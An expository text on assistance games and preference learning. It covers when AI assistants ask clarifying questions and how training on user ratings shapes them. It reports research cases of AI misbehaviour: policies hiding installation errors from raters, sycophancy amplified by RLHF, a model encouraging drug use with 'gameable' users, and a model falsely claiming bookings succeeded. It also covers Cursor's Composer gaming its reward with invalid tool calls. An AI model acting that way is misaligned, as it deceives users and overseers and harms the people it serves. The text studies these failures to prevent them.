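The robot has a set of equally weighted reward models. Half of them predict a 10 per cent chance that she will prefer a blue house, and half predict 90 per cent. For the pie filling, half predict a 30 per cent chance that she will prefer apple, and half predict 70 per cent. We assume for now that the two splits are unrelated, so learning which house she prefers would not help the robot predict which pie she prefers.

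| Question | Predicted probabilities | Variance | Value if the robot must make that choice | Value tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House colour | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Pie filling | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A robot that selects the question with the highest variance will ask about the house, even though it only has to choose a filling tonight. The values in the table come from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a 70 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.85 points. The two fillings look equally good before the robot asks. If Alice says apple, the weight on the models in which apple scores higher rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and apple's expected lead becomes (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.85, or 0.34 points. Choosing apple is then 0.17 points better than picking a filling at random. The same calculation for house colour gives a gain of 0.88 points, but only if the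 robot is going to paint the house, so that question would be more useful than the one about the filling if the chance of having to paint were above 19 per cent.

A question can be useful even when its topic seems unrelated to the task. Suppose the robot has only two reward models. One gives blue a 10 per cent chance and apple 30 per cent, and the other gives them 90 and 70 per cent. Alice's answer about the house would then shift the weights on the models to 90 and 10 per cent, so the robot would also learn a lot about the filling. Asking about the house would be worth 0.34 points tonight, twice as much as asking about the filling directly. A rule that allowed only questions about food would exclude this question, but a calculation of the value of information would count its benefit.

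Preference training gets some of this relevance from its prompts. If developers draw prompts from real use, questions about pies and house paint appear about as often as users raise them, and questions about hiding from aliens hardly appear. When developers then select the most informative pair for each prompt, annotators spend their effort on situations that do come up. This makes the training relevant to users in general, but it does not identify the fact that matters to one user's next decision. Rare requests also get little attention, even when a mistake would be very serious.

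*Efficient Exploration at Scale* took prompts in random order from an internal collection for training language models, and selected only the responses. The researchers suggest extending their method to choose prompts that are likely to produce informative feedback. Choosing prompts by variance alone could bring back the problem of the house colour, because the most informative prompts might be ones that users rarely send.

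### A robot that times its questions

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a robot that asks a question when it expects the answer to improve its next action. Before deployment, they train it on many versions of a task, each with different preferences. For each version, the robot learns the long-run value of every action. During a new task, it keeps a belief about which preferences the person has. At each step, it considers possible questions of the form "should I do this or that?" and works out what each is worth:

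1. For each possible answer, update the belief and find the action with the highest expected value.
2. Average these values, weighted by how likely each answer is.
3. Subtract the expected value of the best action without asking.

The robot asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold, which is set according to how much the robot should avoid bothering the person. The answer changes the robot's belief immediately, without retraining, and the person who gave it benefits during the same task.

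In a simulated driving task, the car has to learn which lane, speed and driving style a person prefers. When it comes up behind a slower car and can't move left, an aggressive driver would want to overtake on the right and a cautious one to slow down. The car asks the person at that point, because the answer determines what it should do.

The researchers compared this method with one that asks when the value of the best action has high variance, and with one that asks at random times. Twenty-two people used all three and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the car asked its questions at important decision points.

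| | Expected value | Variance | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for asking at important points | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Average number of repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

Most of the variance method's questions were repeats. An action's value can remain uncertain even when the same action is best under every plausible preference, so high variance can keep triggering questions whose answers don't change which action is best. Participants also rated the expected-value method higher on four other statements about the car, but its lead over the variance method was statistically significant only for the timing of questions. The speed results include only participants who cared more about speed than about their lane.

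This robot comes close to an assistance policy, but it makes two simplifying assumptions. It estimates the value of each action assuming it will know the person's preferences from the next step on, and the value of each question assuming it will never ask another. Myers and colleagues suggest that the resulting errors may partly cancel out, since the first assumption makes the robot overestimate the value of acting without an answer and the second makes it underestimate that value.

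The pie example shows the effect of the shortcuts. While making the crust, the robot would see no value in asking about the filling, since no answer would change its current action. Putting off the question works well if Alice is still there when the crust is ready. If she has gone out, the robot may wait for her indefinitely, because at every step it assumes that it will know which filling she wants by the next one. An optimal assistant would consider when Alice is likely to leave and return, and might ask her early.

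The method also assumes that people answer immediately, which the researchers acknowledge may be unrealistic in city driving. They propose predicting several steps ahead so that people have more time to respond. Calculating what a question is worth also requires an explicit belief about preferences and a value for every action under each possible set of preferences. A language model that asks a clarifying question usually has neither in explicit form, so it has to learn during training when asking is worthwhile.

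## Whether training on whole conversations yields assistance

Shah considered it possible, on TalkRL, that preference training could produce assistance-like behaviour. Whether it does depends heavily on what the feedback covers. Annotators usually judge one reply at a time, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

Suppose users ask a model for a function that sorts a list of customers, without saying how to sort it. Sixty per cent of them want it sorted by name and 40 per cent by date. The right function is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1 point. The model can either guess that the user wants the list sorted by name or ask.

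Annotators, each with one of these orders in mind, compare the two replies without seeing what would happen next. Those who want names prefer the finished function and those who want dates prefer the question, so the guess wins 60 per cent of comparisons. Over the whole task, however, the guess is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points and the question is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the 60 per cent into a lead of 0.41 points. If the starting model guesses half the time, optimal training with β = 0.1 produces a policy that guesses 98 per cent of the time. Further rounds would not correct this, because the annotators are accurately reporting which of the two replies they prefer.

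Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe the same difficulty. A chatbot should usually answer directly, but when it lacks information, asking a question may be better. A rater cannot tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models often assume one reading of an ambiguous request.

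Showing annotators the whole conversation helps, but their comparisons can still favour guessing over asking. Users who want names get the right function either way, and they prefer not to answer a question first. If everyone always picks the conversation that was better for them, the guess still wins 60 per cent of the time. If their choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the guess wins only 44 per cent of the time, because its one-point advantage among users who want names often loses, while the nine-point advantage of asking among the other users almost never does. Scoring each outcome and averaging the scores avoids the problem, because the average takes into account how much worse a wrong guess is.

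### When conversation training becomes an assistance problem

Now suppose that each conversation starts with a new user whose goal is θ. The policy sees everything said so far but never sees θ, and at the end it receives a reward that depends on θ. Training maximizes

E[R(whole conversation; θ)]

where the average is over users' goals, their replies and the policy's own choices. This is an assistance game in which the human's policy is fixed. The network does not need to store explicit probabilities for θ. But to earn the highest possible reward, it has to act as well as an assistant that updates a belief about θ after every reply.

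Three conditions make this argument work:

- **Goals differ between episodes**, and the opening request does not fully reveal them.
- **The user's own goal determines the score**, and the score covers the final outcome.
- **Users respond during the episode**, in ways that depend on their goals.

The sorting example shows what happens when one of them fails.

| Training set-up | Guess names at once | Ask, then use any answer |
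|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 6 | 9 |
| Every user wants names | 10 | 9 |
| The score reflects the average user's goal | 6 | 4.2 |
| Users never reply | 6 | 5 |

In the third row, a judge gives sorting by name 6 points and sorting by date 4 points for every user. A model that asks will sort by date for 40 per cent of users, so it earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 4.2. Training then penalizes the model for doing what the user requested.

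Common training pipelines each miss at least one condition.

| Pipeline | Hidden goals that differ | Score based on this user's goal | User responds before the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on single replies | Yes, to the extent that annotators differ | No, one reward model serves everyone | No |
| Weekly rounds of Bai and colleagues | Yes, workers choose their own requests | No, the reward model pools their choices | No, each score covers one reply |
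| Personalized reward models | Yes | Approximately | Usually not |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Usually not, since the prompt states the task | Yes, through tests | Usually not |

Training on checkable tasks needs the least modification to become an assistance problem. A developer could make it one by removing part of the task description and giving it to a simulated user, whom the model can ask. Training might not solve that problem, though. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm gave little help in a building game that met all three conditions.

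### Comparing whole conversations

Lang and colleagues tested feedback on whole conversations in simulated lessons. A teacher model explains a topic to a student model that prefers a certain way of learning, such as lectures or class discussion. The teacher does not know this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference labels in place of human raters.

The researchers compared three kinds of feedback. In the simplest, the rater saw two possible replies and judged their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. In the second, the researchers continued the lesson from each reply before the rater compared the results. In the third, the rater compared two complete lessons that could differ from the start.

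RLHF on complete lessons won 55 per cent of comparisons against RLHF on single replies when the teacher had 770 million parameters, and 82 per cent when it had 3 billion. The paper's own algorithm, which trains the policy to produce lessons that the rater prefers to its current ones, did better still. One version beat single-reply RLHF 72 per cent of the time with the smaller teacher and over 90 per cent with the larger one.

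Continuing the lesson from each reply did not close the gap. In a test with a smaller judge, RLHF on complete lessons won 59 per cent of comparisons against this method. Lang and colleagues suggest one reason: estimates of a reply's long-term value become biased as the policy changes. This bias matters particularly for questions, which are worth little until the policy has learned to use the answers.

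The lessons satisfy two of the conditions, because students differ and respond. However, the judge's instructions list general criteria for a good lesson, such as clear presentation and active participation, and do not include the student's preference. A student may complain during the lesson, which gives the judge some evidence of that preference. But a teacher who always held discussions might score well even with students who prefer lectures.

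The same paper includes an example of conversation training that is clearly not assistance. A model plays a car dealer talking to simulated customers, and the reward is the sale price. Finding out what a customer wants might help the dealer, but only by letting it charge more.

### Scoring a question by its results

Zhang and colleagues met all three conditions in a simpler setting, where users ask short factual questions that may have several correct answers. In one example, the right answer depends on what the user means by "football". The researchers created preference data as follows:

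1. The model writes six clarifying questions, and another version of it writes one direct answer.
2. For each answer that human annotators had given, the researchers simulate a user who wants that answer and have this user reply to every clarifying question.
3. A second model reads each reply and gives a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question and the direct answer receive a score, equal to the share of users who get the answer they want. A direct answer wins ties, to discourage needless questions.

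DPO then trains the model on pairs of better and worse candidates. In the sorting example, the question would score 100 per cent and the guess 60 per cent. Averaging scores across users before comparing candidates is essential, because if each user voted separately and ties went to the guess, the guess would win by 60 votes to 40.

The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,960 questions. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the wanted answers that it found.

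| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, plus DPO on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO on simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulated outcomes were a better guide to which questions were useful than the ordinary reward model, which was trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Training was less successful at teaching models when to ask. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask did so about 56 per cent of the time and scored 24.3, while asking equally often at random scored 23.4. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent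 for random choices.

Asking also helped when there was no hidden goal to uncover. On questions with only one correct answer, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it always asked, compared with a rise from 16.8 to 28.2 on ambiguous questions. A likely reason is that the simulated user had the desired answer, which real people asking factual questions usually don't. The researchers rejected replies that contained this answer, but a reply could still give hints.

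### Longer conversations and real users

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to conversations about documents, code and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini plays a user whose goal, such as producing a particular article, is hidden from the model. To score a reply, the researchers simulate the next few turns several times and average the scores of the resulting conversations. A conversation's score is a measure of task success plus another language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

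In one case like the sorting example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply gives complete code but assumes that the user wants to remove punctuation and common words. The other asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code, but the questions get a much higher score based on simulated future turns.

Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt that encouraged questions.

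| Model | Document similarity to the goal (BLEU) | Code that passes tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

In a separate comparison on documents, rewards that accounted for later turns also worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, even when both included the interactivity rating. But because of this rating, the model could earn reward by asking questions whose answers were useless, unlike in an assistance game.

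To test whether this training helps real people, 201 online workers wrote documents with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4 per cent less time. This is the best evidence here that learning from simulated users can carry over to people. However, one participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. A model that kept track of what it knew about the user would not do this.

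The researchers also had the version trained on coding conversations answer questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but the rate on clear questions also rose, from 10 to 28 per cent. GPT-4o asked on only 15 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but on just 4 per cent of the clear ones. Much of what the trained model learned was a tendency to ask more often, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

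### Rewarding the discovery of missing information

An agent often discovers that information is missing only after it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and software tasks built around this problem. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a database query about "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it could read only the task description.

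The agents could ask a simulated human for the missing facts, but they often asked too few questions or the wrong ones. Four leading models from early 2026 completed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide what to ask.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. Both its questions and its completion rate improved on new tasks. Training only on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

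This reward depends on finding gaps, not on satisfying the user. The two coincide in these tasks because the researchers made every gap essential to success. If some gaps were harmless, the model would still be rewarded for asking about them, much like Shah's robot with its question about aliens.

### Errors inherited from simulated users

A policy trained with simulated users learns to respond well to the simulator, including its differences from real people. Simulated users tend to reply immediately and know what they want. Suppose real users in the sorting example answer a question with probability p, and the model guesses names if they don't. Asking is then worth 5 + 4p points. If everyone answers, this is 9 points, but if only one user in five does, it is 5.8, slightly less than guessing without asking. A policy trained with users who always reply would still ask.

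The simulated human in Trinh and colleagues' tasks is especially artificial. It gives the exact missing fact if a question matches a listed gap, and otherwise returns "irrelevant question". Zhang and colleagues used different simulators for training and testing so that their models would not overfit to one. But GPT-4 simulated the users in the test and also wrote the examples used to train the other simulator, so the two simulators may share some errors.

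Most of these simulators also assume that users know everything the task requires. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real interactions between users and coding agents. In 56 per cent of these interactions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52 per cent from the project.

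In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to retry failed payments. The payment records show that customers whose payments timed out have usually been charged already, so a simple retry would charge them twice. The user does not know this, so the agent cannot learn it by asking and has to find it in the records.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, in which simulated users learn about a missing requirement only after the agent's work has gone wrong. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the user's partial instruction than with a full specification. They still fell short after four attempts with feedback. The standard assistance game has a similar limitation, because it assumes that the human knows θ. Its assistant could learn more about the world by exploring, but a designer would have to model a human who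 is also mistaken about what their goal requires.

### How often current models ask

Many models can identify ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5 per cent of them. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers annotators find helpful. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not vary the training to test it.

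Newer agents also rarely ask for clarification, and how often they ask depends on the software around the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred information in 48 tasks and ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and context. Agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6 per cent in the fourth. The average rate varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models.

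The agents' questions were also poorly matched to the missing information. Nobody answered them during the runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer from runs with full information. When the goal was missing, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files, answers would have raised it only from 0 to 3.2 per cent. The agents completed 77.5 per cent of these tasks but broke the unstated restriction every time. They seldom asked about a restriction when they could finish without knowing it.

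### Whether the behaviour carries over

A policy can earn the highest possible reward in training without keeping track of what it doesn't know. Suppose that every training request for a sorted list leaves out the order, while all other requests are complete. A policy that asks a question whenever a request contains the word "sort" earns as much reward as one that detects missing information. After training, though, the keyword policy will ask a needless question when a user requests a list sorted by date, and it will ask nothing when a user requests a report without saying who will read it.

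In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, what the model learned transferred between database and software tasks, which suggests that it learned something broader than a list of keywords. But both kinds of task contained the same types of gap and used the same simulated human.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows that a crude rule can look like good judgement. The benchmark has 156 scenarios in which a model must act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students chose the best response to each. A keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the students' majority choice 69.1 per cent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models tested. But the rule gave different responses to the two scenarios in only 9 of 48 pairs (19 per cent) designed to differ in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo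 a deletion. The models' responses changed in the intended direction in 46 to 71 per cent of the pairs.

One model's rate of acting also varied by 52.5 percentage points across different wordings of the same choice. Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task itself than when it judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. Three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, so a general inability to follow rules does not explain these failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, but it acted equally often in both versions of all 12 pairs designed to vary how serious a mistake would be.

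## Learning from the ratings of the people being served

A product with millions of users gets free feedback through thumbs-up clicks, accepted suggestions and complaints. These ratings come from the people whose goals the policy is meant to serve. But the policy interacts with those people before they rate it, so it can also raise its ratings by influencing them.

Suppose an assistant takes action a and the user responds with a rating f. In preference learning, the rating is the target. The developer trains the policy to choose actions with a high expected rating, E[f | a], or a reward model's estimate of it. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on the reward parameters θ, and the rating is only evidence about them:

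P(θ | f, a) ∝ P(f | θ, a) · P(θ)

The factor P(f | θ, a) is the human model, and it depends on which action the user rated. If nearly everyone approves of flattery, whatever they want, this factor is almost the same for every θ, so a thumbs-up for flattery hardly changes the assistant's belief.

The difference matters more when training is repeated with live users. Behaviour that earned good ratings becomes more common in the next version, which talks to many of the same people. If the first version has led them to expect praise, their ratings of the second will reflect that expectation. Ordinary training reinforces any response with a good rating, including one that earned it by changing the rater, so this can happen without any version planning it.

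### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may approve of a bad result because part of the work is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried to install the program.

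Suppose a successful installation is worth 7 points, skipping it 0, a failure with an error message −5, and a hidden failure −6, because nobody knows to repair it. Half of all attempts succeed, and every success appears in the log. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure and 90 per cent that the assistant skipped the installation.

| Policy | True value | Value as the rater estimates it |
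|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Training on this rater's comparisons favours hiding errors. To prevent that, the rater would have to suspect that more than 83 per cent of silent logs conceal a failure.

Lang, Foote and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better than the truly best one because the rater overestimates it more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, a policy gives up real value so that the rater will not underestimate it. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work and leaves no time to plan. They prove that if each state always looks the same to the rater, any policy that is optimal under RLHF but not in reality must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly optimal policy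 that RLHF would reject. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so more data of the same kind would not help. The problem also extends to DPO.

New rounds of rating could help if raters learned between rounds how the current policy behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would estimate its average value correctly, but the researchers consider this case unrealistic.

### What a policy learns from its users

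People can also prefer a response that is bad for them even when they see all of it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which sycophantic responses raised participants' ratings of response quality by 0.63 points and their likelihood of using the AI again by 0.82. The responses also strengthened participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.08 points and reduced their willingness to repair a conflict by 1.34. A reward based on quality ratings or return visits would increase with the first two changes but would not measure the other two.

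Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training increases agreement with users' false beliefs if the starting model's agreeing responses tend to get higher rewards than its corrections. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 55 per cent of comparisons. The reward for agreement is then 0.2 points higher than the reward for correction. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or 7.4, and the model then agrees 65 per cent of the time. If the model had started at 0.1 per cent, the same training would raise the rate to only 0.7 per cent.

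Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a more extreme case. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round used conversations with the latest policy. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only single responses labelled good or bad, so it suits this kind of feedback. The model learned different behaviours in four settings:

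- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of support. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of making it.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
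- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had been through safety training and the method found new responses only by random sampling.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In this case, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

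Assistance policies and policies trained on users' ratings both adapt to clues about the user. An assistance policy uses those clues to serve the user's goals, while a policy trained on ratings uses them to get approval, so it may give one person good advice and encourage another to take drugs.

The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers call their advice setting unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model can learn from feedback that can be gamed, but not how many real people would give such feedback.

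### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

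OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases. This early assessment does not separate the effect of the click-based reward from that of the other changes.

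User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's other evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, looked good, and the update did well in A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

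*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an online post, argues that A/B testing is a form of optimization, because the developer keeps a change only if a measure such as user retention improves. A company could therefore remove all user ratings from training and still select for models that please users.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later discover that advice was bad, but long-term satisfaction is still a rating, and it misses errors they never discover.

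### Products trained on live use

Some products now fill the "learning after deployment" column that was empty in the earlier comparison of training methods. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

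0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The best policy makes a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before and see fewer unwanted ones.

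Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of evaluations before release. In A/B tests, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

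Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Training originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. As with CollabLLM's interactivity rating, asking a question could improve the reward even if the answer was useless. The developers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

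In chat products, a user's reaction is often a weaker sign of whether the response was useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 per cent of messages. They combined a reward model for these reactions with others for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
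|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. In one example, it answered a greeting with a goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Meta's developers relied less on user reactions when they trained characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions whose main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The researchers found only thumbs-up reactions and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes reliable enough to help select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased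 engagement in week-long A/B tests, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4 per cent.

However, the purpose of this training was engagement, and the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. Independent raters do not protect users' interests if the developer asks the raters to judge something else.

### What independent raters can catch

Supporters of preference learning can reply that further rounds expose such problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users complain when their work goes wrong, so every attempt to exploit the reward leads to a bug report. This is plausible for code that soon fails, but a user who has been flattered may see nothing to complain about.

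The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, also argues that direct user feedback reduces reward hacking because it reflects real preferences. In its A/B test, training on user feedback increased watch time by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.54 per cent for training on a reward model. Direct feedback avoids the reward model's mistakes, but watch time is also a user reaction, so the test does not show whether viewers were better off.

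Independent raters can inspect what users cannot see, such as a failed booking. Williams and colleagues add that the policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it cannot exploit that person's weaknesses. If the policy targets 2 per cent of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one with a targeted user.

The rater still has to recognise the problem. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped falsely claiming success and instead discouraged users from booking, which was harder to detect. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data.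 People with access to the tool's records might do better than these automated checks.

Developers can also correct the reward for a known bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops the trained model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.2 points from agreeing responses would keep the rate of agreement with false beliefs at 20 per cent. This treats ratings partly as evidence, because the developer adjusts them for something that influenced the raters. But the developer must identify the bias first.

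### When an assistant misreads approval

An assistance policy gains nothing directly from a thumbs-up, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion from one. Suppose Alice shows an assistant several drafts of a job application. She wants corrections, but the assistant treats it as equally likely that she wants encouragement. It starts by praising a draft, and she gives it a thumbs-up.

The assistant assumes that people rate accurately. In its human model, they approve 90 per cent of the time when they get what they want and 10 per cent of the time when they do not. Its probability that Alice wants encouragement becomes

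(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

In fact, people enjoy praise, and those who want corrections still approve of it 80 per cent of the time. With the correct human model, the probability would be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

After three thumbs-ups in a row, the first model gives 99.9 per cent and the second 59 per cent.

More ratings may not correct the mistake. Alice approves of praise four times as often as she disapproves, and under the wrong model one thumbs-down cancels only one thumbs-up. If the assistant keeps praising her drafts until it thinks she is more likely to want corrections, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will never switch to correcting them. With the correct model, it would eventually learn that she wants corrections, because people who want corrections give praise a thumbs-down twice as often as people who want encouragement. The assistant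 could learn faster from other evidence, such as whether Alice goes on to revise the letter.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes the same danger when a person mistakenly approves a plan with subtly harmful consequences. A commenter on the post argues that human errors do little damage if the assistant knows exactly how people err, and that the real danger is a wrong human model. One person replies that perfect human models are practically impossible and suggests that the assistant stay uncertain about which model is right. If Alice's assistant gave equal weight to both models, its probability that she wants encouragement would be 67 per cent after one thumbs-up and 74 per cent after three. With enough ratings it would reach the truth, because one of its two models is correct.

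People's feedback also depends on their beliefs about the world. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 participants to judge and correct routes for a game character near cliffs. They told some participants that the ground was slippery and others that it was stable, but gave everyone the same goal. These instructions changed participants' beliefs about the ground, which changed their feedback in comparisons, corrections and interventions to stop a route. A system that assumed everyone knew the true conditions could mistake a fear of slipping for a preference for long routes.

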